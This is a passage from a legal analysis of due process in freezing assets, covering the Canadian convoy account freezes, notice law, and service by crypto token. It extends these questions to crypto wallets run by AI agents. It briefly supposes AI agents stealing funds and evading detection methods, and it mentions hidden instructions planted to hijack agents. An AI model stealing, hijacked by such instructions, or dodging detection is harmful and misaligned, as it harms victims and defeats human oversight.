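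The order applied to anyone "engaged, directly or indirectly," in activities that the emergency regulations prohibited, with no list of designated persons. Each company had to determine continuously whether it held such a person's property. The prohibited activities included giving property to participants in certain assemblies. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) points out that this covered people who brought food or water to peaceful protesters while others blocked traffic.

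The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) gave financial companies the names of about 57 people and entities. Its *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022) described them as influencers in the Ottawa protest and vehicle owners or drivers who would not leave, and denied that the RCMP had provided a list of donors. Two days later, in *Enforcement under the Emergencies Act* (2022), the RCMP said the companies were responsible for deciding what to freeze. When companies asked how to identify others, the police told them to "leverage the news" and use social media, according to meeting notes that the court cited.

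Companies froze about 257 accounts, or between four and five for each name. An official testified that the total was roughly 260 accounts and C$7.8 million, an average of C$30,000 each (openparliament.ca, 2022). Most companies seem to have stayed close to the police list. A credit union representative testified that credit unions had frozen fewer than ten accounts beyond it, according to openparliament.ca's record of another hearing. The companies' caution therefore limited the damage more than the wording of the order did.

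#### No notice, no appeal and no exception for joint accounts

The order did not require anyone to notify the owner or provide a way to appeal. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told a parliamentary committee that owners who discovered a freeze could contact their bank. But the bank might know only that the police had supplied a name, and it had little reason to take the owner's side. The order protected companies from civil lawsuits for complying with it but gave no similar protection to a company that wrongly left an account open.

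When one holder of a joint account was a designated person, the other lost access too. The Canadian Bankers Association testified that a freeze typically covers the whole joint account and that the order had no humanitarian exceptions (openparliament.ca, 2022). The association had asked the finance department for exceptions, but the order ended before the department decided. In court, the government defended freezing joint accounts by arguing that protesters could otherwise have kept using the money through a spouse. This is a real risk, but a fixed weekly allowance for the other holder would have reduced it while still letting the household buy groceries.

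The RCMP began sending companies updated information on February 21, and the government ended the emergency on February 23. Not every account reopened immediately. According to CTV News' *'Freedom Convoy' organizer suing Ottawa for using Emergencies Act to freeze accounts*, organizer Chris Barber claims in a lawsuit that one of his accounts stayed frozen for nine days and another until the following month, and that he could not pay for food, fuel or medicine.

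The usual reason for skipping notice was also weak. The RCMP has acknowledged using the order to "strongly encourage" people to leave the protests. Unlike a freeze meant to preserve stolen money, one meant to change people's behavior works better with a warning. The government could have told the 57 that their accounts would be frozen in 24 hours unless they left. Its concern about money funding the blockades was a better reason for surprise, but that applies more to protest funds than to a driver's household account.

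#### What the courts decided

In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the government had acted unreasonably in declaring the emergency and that parts of its measures violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. A year earlier, a public inquiry had found that the government met the legal threshold for declaring an emergency. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal on January 16, 2026.

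The appeal court found that the order's rules on sharing information violated section 8 of the Charter, which covers searches and seizures. The rules made companies give customers' financial details to the police or the intelligence service without a warrant, on the low standard of "reason to believe". The court did not hold that freezing the accounts was an unreasonable seizure, because it reasoned that section 8 protects privacy and not the enjoyment of property. An American court would probably treat the freeze itself as a seizure, because the Fourth Amendment also protects possession.

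The Federal Court of Appeal found that the banks were not state actors, but that the order had "effectively deputized" them as agents of the RCMP. It called the idea that a bank might identify its customers from news reports "troubling in the extreme". The court proposed four safeguards for information-sharing, each of which would also have improved the freeze: a reliable source of information, a higher standard of suspicion, prior authorization and a way for people to challenge what had happened.

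No court has yet decided whether the freeze violated the due process protections in the Canadian Bill of Rights, a separate statute. The protesters who raised that argument had not had their accounts frozen, and the two men in the case whose accounts were frozen did not raise it on appeal. In March 2026, the government asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the case (Attorney General of Canada, *Applicant’s Memorandum of Argument*, 2026). The court agreed on October 22 and also accepted cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups. Its docket, *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), lists filings scheduled into May 2027 but no hearing date.

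### Freezing a whole class of agents

A government might want to issue a similar order if agents running one AI model began stealing. The quickest order to write would tell every exchange, bank and issuer to freeze any wallet that such an agent controls. This would repeat the main defect of the Canadian order, which was that companies had to identify the targets. Identifying them would also be harder, because a bank can match a protester's name to an account, but a blockchain address does not show which model is using it.

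Companies would then guess which wallets to freeze. If the order punished them for missing a wallet but protected them when they froze the wrong one, they would freeze many wallets, and if few of the agents were stealing, most of those wallets would belong to innocent owners. Like the spouse with a joint account, an owner who shares a main balance with an agent would be cut off from their own money because of what the other user might do.

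Releasing wrongly frozen wallets would also take time. Circle needed five days to release five wallets when only 16 were frozen. If a class freeze caught 1,000 innocent owners and an issuer could review 20 requests a day, the last owner would wait 50 working days. Before ordering a freeze of this size, a government should find out how many reviewers the issuer has, and freeze no more wallets than they can review promptly.

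If one developer runs the model, the developer can often stop all of the agents at once by shutting off access to it. Doing so would disrupt people who rely on the agents, but far less than freezing their savings would. It wouldn't stop a downloaded model running on other people's computers, or a thief who has copied the wallet's key.

For those cases, officials can define the group by evidence about the money. An order to freeze "every address that received coins from this theft, as listed in the attached schedule" might cover hundreds of wallets, but someone has checked each one, and an owner can dispute the link that put their address on the list. Officials can add addresses as the coins move if they go back to the judge with evidence for each addition. An issuer can carry out such an order without knowing anything about AI.

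## Giving notice and reasons after the freeze

An owner can dispute the evidence used to put a wallet on a freeze list only after learning that the list exists and what the evidence is. But the government may not know who the owner is, and it may not want to reveal how it found the wallet.

### Reaching a holder nobody can name

The American rule on notice comes from *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950). A New York bank had pooled 113 trusts in one fund and asked a court to approve its accounts, which would stop beneficiaries from suing over how it had managed the money. It notified them only through a newspaper advertisement. The Supreme Court held that notice must be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances," to tell people about the case and let them object. The advertisement was enough for beneficiaries whom the bank could not identify with reasonable effort,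 but not for those whose names and addresses it had on file.

*Jones v. Flowers* (2006) held that Arkansas should have taken further reasonable steps to notify a homeowner before selling his house for unpaid taxes, because it knew its letters had not reached him. Gary Jones had moved out of the house, in Little Rock, and the property taxes went unpaid after he paid off the mortgage. The state sent certified letters there, but nobody was home to sign for them, and the post office returned them marked "unclaimed". The state also published a notice in a newspaper, then sold the house for about $21,000, roughly a quarter of its value. The Court said the state could have sent ordinary mail or posted a notice on the door, but did not have to look for Jones's new address.

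Neither decision requires the owner to receive the notice. But a holder is not "unknown" just because a blockchain address has no name attached. The exchange that sent the wallet its first coins may have a copy of the holder's passport, and the wallet company or the AI provider may have billing details. An official who hasn't asked those companies will struggle to claim to have made a reasonable effort.

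If the search fails, the government can give notice by publication instead. Supplemental Rule G of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers civil forfeiture cases, requires the government to send direct notice to anyone who, based on the facts it knows, reasonably appears to have a claim to the property. In most cases the government must also publish a notice, either in a newspaper once a week for three weeks or on an official website for 30 days in a row. People who get no direct notice have 60 days from the first day of the online posting to file a claim.

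Rule G applies only once there is a forfeiture case, which may be months after the freeze. A judge who grants a freeze can order the same kind of publication immediately. The notice should include the wallet's full address, because a holder who finds they can't move their coins will probably search for that address.

English courts sometimes let claimants sue "persons unknown". In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance* (2019), the UK Supreme Court refused to let a woman sue an unidentified hit-and-run driver, because nobody could deliver the papers to someone known only as the car's driver. Lord Sumption reasoned that a court has no jurisdiction over people who have not had enough notice to be heard. The unknown holder of a cryptocurrency wallet is easier to sue, because the claimant can describe the holder by the wallet's address and send a message to it.

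The description of the defendants also determines who can breach the order. In *Fetch.ai v Persons Unknown* (2021), which followed a theft from a crypto account, the High Court distinguished the thieves from people who had received the coins innocently. Without that distinction, a trader who had never heard of the theft could have breached the order by spending the coins in their wallet.

### Notice by token

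Two courts allowed plaintiffs to give notice by crypto token within weeks of each other in 2022. One was the High Court in London, in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*. Fabrizio D'Aloia, an Italian businessman, alleged that a fake trading website had cheated him out of about $2.3 million in Tether and USDC. The court let him serve the website's operators by email and by sending a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique crypto token that can carry a document, to the wallets where he had first sent his coins. The judge thought the NFT would make the operators more likely to learn of the case.

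In *LCX AG v. John Doe*, the Liechtenstein exchange LCX had lost about $8 million to hackers and traced some of it to an address holding about $1.3 million in USDC. A New York judge ordered a freeze and let LCX's lawyers give notice by sending the address a token containing a link to the court papers. The linked page recorded whether anyone clicked.

An issuer's freeze does not block this method, because the notice is a different token from the frozen stablecoin. But even a human holder may never see the notice. Scammers send unsolicited tokens containing links, so some wallet apps hide such tokens and careful users don't click them. Holders are more likely to believe a token that gives the court's name, the case number and instructions to look up the case on the court's own website than one that gives a link.

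Good notice also doesn't strengthen the underlying evidence. D'Aloia's claim against one exchange failed at trial in 2024 because he could not show that his coins had reached the wallet in question.

### When only software reads the message

A message that only software reads does not by itself inform anyone. In ordinary agency law, telling a company's employee something can count as telling the company, because the employee has a duty to pass it on. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so a program's "knowledge" does not pass to its owner in this way. An AI agent's wallet is more like a mailbox than an employee, and leaving a letter in a mailbox is valid notice if the sender has good reason to think a person collects the mail.

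A token sent to an AI agent as notice of a freeze will often reach an owner who supervises the agent, because the owner will look into why the agent's next payment failed and find the token. But a well-designed agent may discard the token unread. Attackers hide instructions in messages to take control of AI systems, so developers train and program agents to distrust text from strangers. A recorded click on a link in the notice is also weak evidence that the owner read it, because software can open links.

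If nobody supervises the agent, a token alone is close to what the Court in *Mullane* called a "mere gesture". A court would probably still accept it if officials also made a real search for a human holder and published a notice, because courts have long accepted newspaper notices that the intended readers were unlikely to see. Officials who have evidence that only software reads the wallet's messages are in the same position as the state when its letters to Jones came back. They should contact people who might know of an owner, including the developer, the company renting out the servers, and anyone who has recently paid or hired the agent.

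Weak notice does less harm while the coins are still frozen, because a court can hear an owner who turns up four months later. If the government has already sold the coins, it may be too late.

### Who may object

An American court will hear an objection only from someone with a legal stake in the property, such as ownership, possession or a lien. Under the civil forfeiture statute, someone with only a general unsecured claim against another person's property does not count as an "owner" who can claim innocence. In the United Kingdom, anyone affected by the freezing order can object.

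| Who is objecting | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| The person who funded the agent's wallet | Yes | Yes |
| The developer of the agent | Only with an interest in the coins themselves | Only if the freeze affects the developer |
| A customer who paid the agent in advance | Usually not, unless the coins are held in trust for the customer | Probably |
| A supplier with an unpaid bill | Usually not, without a lien on the coins | Probably |
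| A payee whose own wallet is frozen because of coins the agent sent | Yes | Yes |

Suppose 60 customers have each paid an agent $500 for market research when officials freeze its wallet. Together they are owed $30,000 worth of work, but an American court would probably treat them as unsecured creditors and refuse to hear them. That may not matter if the agent has an owner who will fight the freeze, but without one, the people who lose most may have no right to object and the government could win unopposed. A judge could ask an independent lawyer to argue against the freeze, as English courts sometimes do by appointing an "advocate to the court".

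No court appears to have let an AI system object for itself or own property. The nearest rulings concern Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist who tried to register works and inventions in the names of his machines. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that an inventor must be a person and that his machine was not one. The D.C. Circuit rejected his copyright application in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), partly because the Copyright Act is written on the assumption that an author can own property. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person.

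A lawyer arguing for an AI could cite *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), in which the Ninth Circuit thought a macaque could meet the constitutional requirements for suing over photographs it had taken. The macaque still lost because the copyright statute does not let animals sue. An AI would face the same problem with the freezing statutes, which refer to persons and owners. It also could not sign a claim under penalty of perjury, as Rule G requires.

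If the wallet is held through a company, the company can own the coins and object to the freeze, even if an AI makes all its decisions, but it needs a lawyer in federal court. The lawyer will want to know which human has authority to give instructions, and the answer may identify the owner the government was looking for.

### Foreign holders and the Albanese case

Francesca Albanese is an Italian lawyer who reports to the United Nations on human rights in the Palestinian territories. In July 2025, the US government put her on its sanctions list for urging the International Criminal Court to prosecute Israeli and American nationals. She lives in Tunisia but owns a condominium in Washington with her husband, Massimiliano Cali. Judge Richard Leon's opinion, attached to the ACLU's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), describes the effects. Her American bank removed her from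 the couple's joint account, several European banks turned her away, and a health insurer stopped paying her bills. The Office of Foreign Assets Control later allowed the family to sell the condominium, but any proceeds would go into a blocked account.

The UN refused to let Albanese sue, so Cali and their daughter, an American citizen, sued in February 2026. Leon found that both had suffered harm of their own. Cali's harm included the restrictions on the condominium, which suggests that the co-owner of a frozen wallet could also sue. Because Albanese could not sue, Leon also let her family assert her rights.

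On May 13, Leon barred the government from enforcing the sanctions against Albanese. He based the injunction only on free speech. The family also claimed in their complaint that the government had violated the Fourth and Fifth Amendments, but they did not ask for an injunction on those grounds, and Leon did not consider whether Albanese had received enough notice or a fair hearing. The case is therefore not a precedent on due process in freezing assets.

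Albanese's case shows how little a temporary victory may be worth to someone whose money is frozen. OFAC posted a notice that it was not enforcing the sanctions while the injunction was in effect, but at first it left her name on the list. A commentary, *OFAC albanese notice*, pointed out that this left unclear what would happen to her blocked property and whether OFAC could later punish people for dealing with her if it won on appeal, so a cautious bank would have waited. *Judge Leon's Preliminary Injunction to Remove Albanese from Sanctions List* (Woldemariam, 2026) reports that her name came off the list but was back by May 27.

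On June 15, the D.C. Circuit in *Cali v. Trump* (2026) let the government enforce the sanctions during its appeal, as long as it respected the family's existing licenses. In a statement attached to the order, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the First Amendment does not protect what foreigners say abroad. Judge Karen Henderson joined the statement, but the third judge did not. Katsas added that foreigners can use the Fifth Amendment to protect property located in the United States, and that Albanese "perhaps could have argued" that she had not received due process over the condominium.

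The appeal still appears to be pending in early December 2026. *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that a separate ruling on November 23 stops the government from punishing any American for sharing information with Albanese or the ICC. That ruling protects Americans' speech but does not give Albanese a hearing about her property.

Three ICC judges argue more directly, in a June 2026 complaint, that the sanctions take property without due process, as JURIST's *ICC judges sue Trump for unconstitutional sanctions* (2026) reports. Only two of them, Kimberly Prost and Solomy Bossa, make the Fifth Amendment argument in their later request for an injunction, the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Memorandum of law in support for preliminary injunction* (2026).

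#### Are a foreigner's coins in the United States?

A dispute over a foreign holder's frozen crypto will probably be about where the coins are. IEEPA lets the government block property only if it is subject to American jurisdiction. If Circle freezes the USDC of a holder in Lisbon on OFAC's orders, the holder can argue that a connection to the United States strong enough to let the government block the coins also entitles the holder to due process.

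Despite the appeal of this argument, a similar owner lost in *Rusaviainvest, OOO v. Yellen*. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Challenge to OFAC Blocking Order*, a Moscow company was buying a used airplane from an airline in Uzbekistan, and JPMorgan Chase and Deutsche Bank in the United States blocked the $1.4 million it sent through them. OFAC told the company that a sanctioned person had an interest in the transfer but never named the person or described the interest. The judge held that the company had no due process rights because it had no ties to the United States. He also noted that its complaint did not include a due process claim.

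The Lisbon holder has a better case than the Moscow company. In *Shipping Corp. of India v. Jaldhi Overseas* (2009), another federal appeals court held that money passing through an intermediary bank belongs to neither the sender nor the recipient. But coins in a wallet still belong to whoever owned them before the freeze. A holder who keeps coins in an account at an American exchange has an even stronger claim, since the D.C. Circuit has counted even a small American bank account in a foreign group's favor. An official can avoid the dispute by giving foreign holders the same notice and reasons as Americans, which takes little extra work.

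Location matters less in the United Kingdom. The Convention protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", and a foreigner with a frozen account at a British bank can apply to the magistrates like anyone else.

### Evidence the government will not show

The government may say it cannot explain a freeze without revealing an informant, a surveillance program or the way it detects rogue agents. American courts are the most willing to accept this. In *Ralls*, the wind farm case, the company had met officials and sent them a presentation before the President ordered it to sell. The D.C. Circuit held that this was not enough, because Ralls had not known which concerns it needed to answer. But the court required the government to share only its unclassified evidence.

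*Nabizada v. Rubio*, decided in August 2026, shows the limits of that rule. OFAC had blocked Kamaluddin Nabizada's assets in May 2022 for helping a branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guard sell oil. A press release also mentioned a corruption scheme at Kabul Bank and a company he had once managed. Nabizada challenged these statements when he asked OFAC to reconsider. OFAC refused 17 months later, explaining that neither the bank nor the company was a basis for its decision.

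In the opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *Nabizada v. Blinken* (2026), Judge Amir Ali upheld the block after reading the classified record in private. Nabizada had not pleaded a due process claim, but Ali added that one would have failed anyway because OFAC had released the unclassified record and told Nabizada the basic charge. The passages Ali quoted mention "tens of thousands of tons of oil" but no ship, date or buyer. An innocent man could deny that charge but would find it very hard to disprove. The D.C. Circuit has recognized that the risk of error is especially high when the government relies on evidence the owner can't see, so it is odd that the owner may get so little information in its place.

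British courts require more disclosure. *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009) concerned men under curfew on suspicion of terrorism. The government had shown its secret evidence to special advocates, lawyers who represent a person's interests in closed hearings but generally can't talk to that person after seeing the evidence. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that each man had to know enough about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions. The government could keep its sources and the details secret, but it could not disclose only general assertions if its case against someone depended decisively on secret evidence.

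In 2010, the Court of Appeal applied this standard to a financial restriction, a Treasury order barring British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank. The Supreme Court ruled for the bank in 2013 on other grounds, because the Treasury had given it no chance to respond before the order and had not justified singling it out from other Iranian banks. The order did not freeze the bank's assets, so the usual reason for acting without warning was weaker.

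Special advocates are available only in the higher courts. In a contested account-freezing case before magistrates, an agency that won't show the owner a piece of evidence usually can't rely on it.

The European Union's top court has given the most practical guidance, in two judgments about Yassin Kadi. The EU froze the Saudi businessman's assets in 2001 because the UN had listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. In 2008, the court annulled the freeze as it applied to him because the EU had not told him the evidence or let him respond. The EU then sent him a summary of its reasons and kept the freeze in place. In 2013, the court ruled for him again. It found most of the reasons specific enough to answer, but the EU had no evidence to support them. The court rejected another reason, an allegation that Albanian firms had passed money to extremists, as too vague because it did not identify the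 firms, the dates or the extremists.

| | What the owner must learn | If the government refuses |
|---|---|---|
| US sanctions cases | The unclassified evidence, and in limited cases a summary of the rest | The judge can read the classified evidence alone and rely on it |
| UK, where *AF (No 3)* applies | Enough about the allegations to answer them | The government cannot rely on that part of its case |
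| EU | Specific reasons, and the evidence or a summary of it where possible | The court ignores evidence it has not seen, and may give less weight to evidence the owner has not seen |

Kadi won twice at the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg, but a federal judge in Washington upheld the US freeze on his assets in 2012.

### Model logs and detection methods

Most evidence about an AI agent will not be classified. IEEPA lets a judge read classified evidence without showing it to the owner of the frozen assets, but a company's logs or a vendor's detection software aren't classified merely because they are private. Courts normally protect trade secrets with an order that lets the other side's lawyers and experts see them but not publish them.

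A Texas case suggests what happens if the vendor refuses. Houston's school district rated teachers with a secret algorithm and could dismiss those with low scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no way to check whether their scores were right. He thought the district should stop using the scores for dismissals if it couldn't explain them, but that the vendor could keep its algorithm secret.

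The same approach works for a freeze. Officials have a fair reason to hide how they spot rogue agents, since an agent that knew the method could avoid it, but they have much less reason to hide what they think happened to the money. The owner can usually answer the case after seeing the wallet's transactions and log entries, with other customers' data removed. If the only evidence is a score that the government will not explain, the owner cannot rebut it, and officials should look for better evidence before freezing the assets.

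The following statement, about an invented theft, keeps the detection method secret. This is fair because the case for the freeze does not depend on the method. The statement also meets the Ninth Circuit's demand in *Al Haramain* for timely and complete reasons.

> **To anyone with an interest in the USDC at this address:** [full address]. On March 2, 2027, a federal court ordered Circle to stop all transfers of USDC from this address. The order does not change who owns the coins, and it ends on March 16 unless the court extends it. You can confirm that this notice is genuine by looking up case number [number] on the court's website. On February 27, someone used a stolen password to take 1,900,000 USDC from Harlow Freight's exchange account. Within 31 hours, 240,000 of those coins had reached this address through three others. The attached list gives the time, amount and transaction number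 of each transfer, which you can check on the public blockchain. The government believes that these coins are the proceeds of wire fraud. It did not warn you first because the coins had moved repeatedly since the theft. The address holds another 35,000 USDC that the government does not connect to the theft, but Circle cannot freeze part of a balance. You can ask now for the release of these coins. The government believes that an AI agent signs transfers from this address, and does not know who operates it. Using an agent is lawful and is not a reason for the freeze. The government has fully described its detection method to the judge but is withholding it from this notice, because publishing it would help others avoid detection. It does not rely on this method to connect the coins to the theft. You can challenge the freeze by showing, for example, that a transfer on the list is wrong, or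 that you accepted the coins as payment without reason to know that they were stolen. The court will hear objections on March 11 at 10 a.m. You or your lawyer can contact [name, telephone number and email address] before then.

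## The hearing after the freeze, and money for living costs and lawyers

The notice about Harlow Freight's coins set a hearing nine days after the freeze. The government more or less has to move that quickly because a temporary restraining order has a 14-day limit. Many other freezes have no such limit, and due process doesn't set a fixed deadline. The U.S. Supreme Court has rejected a delay that could outlast a 15-day penalty and accepted one of 18 months, so the reason for a delay can matter more than its length.

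### How long an owner may have to wait

John Barchi trained harness racehorses in New York. In June 1976 one of them, Be Alert, finished second at Monticello Raceway and then failed a drug test. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him, but the state suspended his license for 15 days. He could ask for a hearing, but state law set no deadline for holding one and gave the racing board up to 30 days afterwards to decide. He might have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it.

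In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court let the state suspend Barchi, a horse trainer, before a hearing because his horse's failed drug test gave it probable cause. But the Court held that the later hearing had to begin and end "without appreciable delay". The state had offered no reason for waiting, and it had as much interest as Barchi in finding out whether he had cheated. A ten-day freeze with a hearing on the twelfth day would have the same defect.

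The Court was more tolerant of delay in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, had suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements to the agency. A statute entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within 60 days after that. The FDIC scheduled his hearing for 19 days after he asked, but he sued before it took place.

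The Supreme Court unanimously agreed that a 90-day wait would not always violate due process. It considered how much the delay would harm the suspended man, why the government needed the time, and how likely it was that the suspension was a mistake. It gave most weight to the risk of a mistake, which was low because a grand jury had independently found probable cause. He had no automatic right to call witnesses, and the hearing officer could decide whether written evidence was enough.

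An agency can't safely rely on *Mallen* to justify a 90-day wait if nobody outside the agency has checked the tracing result behind the freeze. A judge's approval would help, but a judge's brief review of one side's affidavit provides less assurance than a grand jury's indictment.

The 18-month delay came in *United States v. $8,850* (1983). Mary Josephine Vasquez flew into Los Angeles from Canada in September 1975 and declared that she was carrying no more than $5,000. A customs inspector found $8,850 and seized all of it. Customs spent months looking for a link to drugs and found none. Prosecutors then charged her with lying to the inspector and failing to report the cash. A jury convicted her only of lying, and an appeals court later reversed that conviction. The government didn't file a forfeiture case until March 1977.

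The Supreme Court judged the delay by four factors borrowed from the law on speedy criminal trials: its length, the government's reason for it, whether the owner had asked for a hearing, and whether the delay had harmed the owner. It found the 18-month delay significant but justified. Officials had been considering Vasquez's request for the money, and the criminal case might have made a separate forfeiture case unnecessary. She had asked about her request several times but had never sought a court hearing. The delay had not weakened her defense, since she admitted the facts that made the money forfeitable. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting alone, called the delay a flagrant violation of the Fifth Amendment because nothing the officials did in those 18 months had prevented them from going to court.

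Owners who wait without pressing the government to act can therefore weaken their own case. Vasquez could have asked customs to send the matter to prosecutors, moved for the return of the money, or sued to make the government either file a forfeiture case or return it. The fourth factor mainly concerns lost witnesses and evidence, so a shop that closes for lack of cash but keeps good records may have suffered little harm of that kind.

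Congress has since set deadlines for most federal civil forfeitures. After a seizure, the government normally has 60 days to send notice, the owner gets at least 35 days to file a claim, and the government then has 90 days to file a case or return the property. An owner who uses all 35 days could wait 185 days for the case to begin.

### *Culley v. Marshall*

In February 2019, police in Alabama found marijuana and a loaded gun in Halima Culley's car while her son was driving it. That same month, police found methamphetamine in a car that Lena Sutton had lent to a friend. Officers seized both cars, and the state filed forfeiture cases 10 and 13 days later. Both women recovered their cars as innocent owners, Culley after 20 months and Sutton after 15. They caused much of the delay themselves. Culley took six months to answer the complaint and another year to argue that she was an innocent owner,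 and Sutton at first didn't respond at all.

The car owners sued for damages, arguing that a judge should have held an early hearing on whether the police could keep the cars while the forfeiture cases were pending. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3. It held that when a state seizes personal property and seeks its forfeiture, due process requires a timely forfeiture hearing but not a separate preliminary hearing.

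Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that *$8,850* and *United States v. Von Neumann*, a 1986 case about an undeclared car, had settled the question. He did not apply the *Mathews* test, but thought it would lead to the same result because an extra hearing would interfere with work such as finding other claimants and coordinating with prosecutors. He also found no American statute before the late 20th century that required such a hearing. Owners who want their property back sooner can use the four factors to argue that the forfeiture hearing itself is late.

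Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an early hearing could be essential when the police profit from keeping property. Agencies in 32 states and the federal government keep the proceeds from property they take through forfeiture. She cited an investigation that found more than 500 instances in one Massachusetts county in which law enforcement had held property for at least ten years before starting a forfeiture case.

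Sotomayor also argued that the majority had misread the older cases. Vasquez and Von Neumann had allegedly broken customs rules themselves and complained only that the government was slow. Neither was an innocent owner asking a judge to check whether the seizure had any basis. She would have let lower courts examine each state's system separately. Alabama, for instance, let owners recover a car by posting a bond, which was not possible under a New York City system she had helped strike down as an appeals judge in 2002.

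Her reading of the two precedents is more convincing than the majority's. But Culley and Sutton were poor examples of owners who needed another hearing, because each got her car back soon after asking the court to rule that she was innocent. The decision may also be less secure than the vote suggests, because five of the nine justices expressed serious concerns about the wider system. Besides the three dissenters, Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed with the result but questioned whether due process permits modern civil forfeiture outside its traditional uses in shipping, customs and tax.

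### Freezes that no forfeiture case follows

*Culley* was about cars, but it covers personal property generally and relies on a case about cash. The government can therefore cite it when seizing money, and probably crypto, for forfeiture. It helps the government much less when no forfeiture case follows, because the Supreme Court counted on the forfeiture hearing to protect the owner. The Court also said in a footnote that it was not addressing any other due process issue in civil forfeiture.

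Several kinds of freeze may never lead to a forfeiture hearing. OFAC can block an account for years without trying to forfeit it, a court may freeze coins for a victim's civil claim, and an official may ask an issuer to hold a wallet while the official decides what to do. Owners in these cases can still rely on *Barchi*, *Mallen* and *Di-Chem*, which concerned a frozen bank account in Georgia.

The government could reasonably respond for a few weeks that it is still considering forfeiture. But the Supreme Court wrote in *$8,850* that officials can normally decide fairly quickly whether to seek it, so the need to investigate would only rarely justify a long delay.

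*Culley* also gives agencies an incentive to take the more drastic step of seizing assets rather than restraining them. An owner can get an early hearing if the government obtains an ex parte restraining order before filing a forfeiture case, but the Constitution requires no early hearing if the government seizes the coins with a warrant and promptly files for forfeiture. Legislatures can correct this. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, Alabama already let innocent owners request an expedited hearing.

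### Who has to prove what

At most hearings after a freeze, the side that wants to keep the money frozen has to justify the freeze. This is sensible because the owner had no chance to respond beforehand. The main exceptions are OFAC blocks and claims of innocent ownership.

| Type of hearing | Who must prove what | What the owner can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary injunction after a TRO | The applicant must show that it is likely to win and that the money would otherwise be lost | All of it |
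| Civil restraint before a forfeiture complaint | The government must show a substantial probability of winning, and that the need for the order outweighs the hardship | The alleged crime, its link to the money, and the hardship |
| Criminal restraint after an indictment | The government must show probable cause that the money is connected to the charge | The connection, but not the grand jury's finding of a probable crime |
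| Civil forfeiture trial | The government must show that the money is more likely than not forfeitable, and an innocent owner must prove innocence | All of it |
| Lawsuit over an OFAC block | The owner must show that the decision was arbitrary, lacked substantial evidence or was otherwise unlawful | The reasons and any evidence OFAC has disclosed |
| Application to end a UK account freezing order | The officer must show reasonable grounds for suspicion | The suspicion, and whether the first application was fair |

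The injunction hearing is especially important because owners usually can't appeal a temporary restraining order. In a banking case, the Fifth Circuit (1994) dismissed an appeal against such an order for that reason, but it reviewed the injunction that followed and found that the owners had received due process.

To prove innocence in a federal civil forfeiture case, people who owned the property at the time of the crime must show that they didn't know about the crime, or that they did what they reasonably could to stop it once they knew. People who acquired the property later must show that they paid for it without reason to suspect it was subject to forfeiture. An owner whose agent accepted stolen coins could argue that a warning only the agent had processed did not count as the owner's knowledge. That argument would be much weaker if the agent had sent the owner three alerts about the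 payment.

### Money for a defense lawyer

Kerri Kaley sold medical devices for a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. A federal grand jury indicted her and her husband, Brian, for reselling stolen devices and laundering the proceeds. The Kaleys said the devices were surplus stock that hospitals didn't want. The government obtained an order freezing assets connected to the alleged crimes, including a $500,000 certificate of deposit that the couple planned to spend on lawyers.

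The Kaleys wanted a judge to decide whether there was probable cause for the charges. In *Kaley v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held, 6–3, that the grand jury had already answered that question conclusively. The Court reasoned that if a grand jury's finding is enough to jail a person before trial, it is also enough to freeze that person's money. A hearing would also let defendants preview the prosecution's evidence.

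The Supreme Court majority doubted that such hearings would correct many mistakes. One group of lawyers had cited 25 reported cases in which judges held hearings on pretrial freezes. The defendant lost 24 of them and won the other, but an appeals court reversed that decision. The majority acknowledged that these figures could be misleading, because prosecutors with weak cases might have dropped the freeze before a hearing. Grand juries also hear only the prosecution's side, and a jury later acquitted another sales representative whom the same grand jury had charged.

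Lower courts let indicted defendants who need money for a lawyer dispute whether the frozen assets are connected to the charge, although the Supreme Court has not decided whether the Constitution requires this. For example, the Kaleys' trial judge released $63,000 because the written evidence did not connect it to the alleged offenses. People who have not been indicted are in a better position, because the criminal forfeiture statute itself requires a hearing before a longer freeze. An indictment removes that statutory right and adds to the evidence against the owner.

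Two years later, the Court protected "untainted" money, meaning money not traceable to the alleged crimes. Prosecutors accused Sila Luis of obtaining about $45 million through health care fraud and said she had spent nearly all of it. They froze her remaining $2 million, including money that both sides agreed was untainted. The government wanted to preserve it to pay penalties and repay victims.

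In *Luis v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the government could not freeze money unconnected to the alleged crime if the defendant needs it to hire a lawyer. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for four justices, compared the government to a creditor that has something like a lien on the proceeds of a crime but, before conviction, at most an unsecured claim on the defendant's other property. Justice Clarence Thomas supplied the fifth vote on historical grounds. Justice Anthony Kennedy argued in dissent that the government should be able to preserve any property that the defendant would probably forfeit if convicted.

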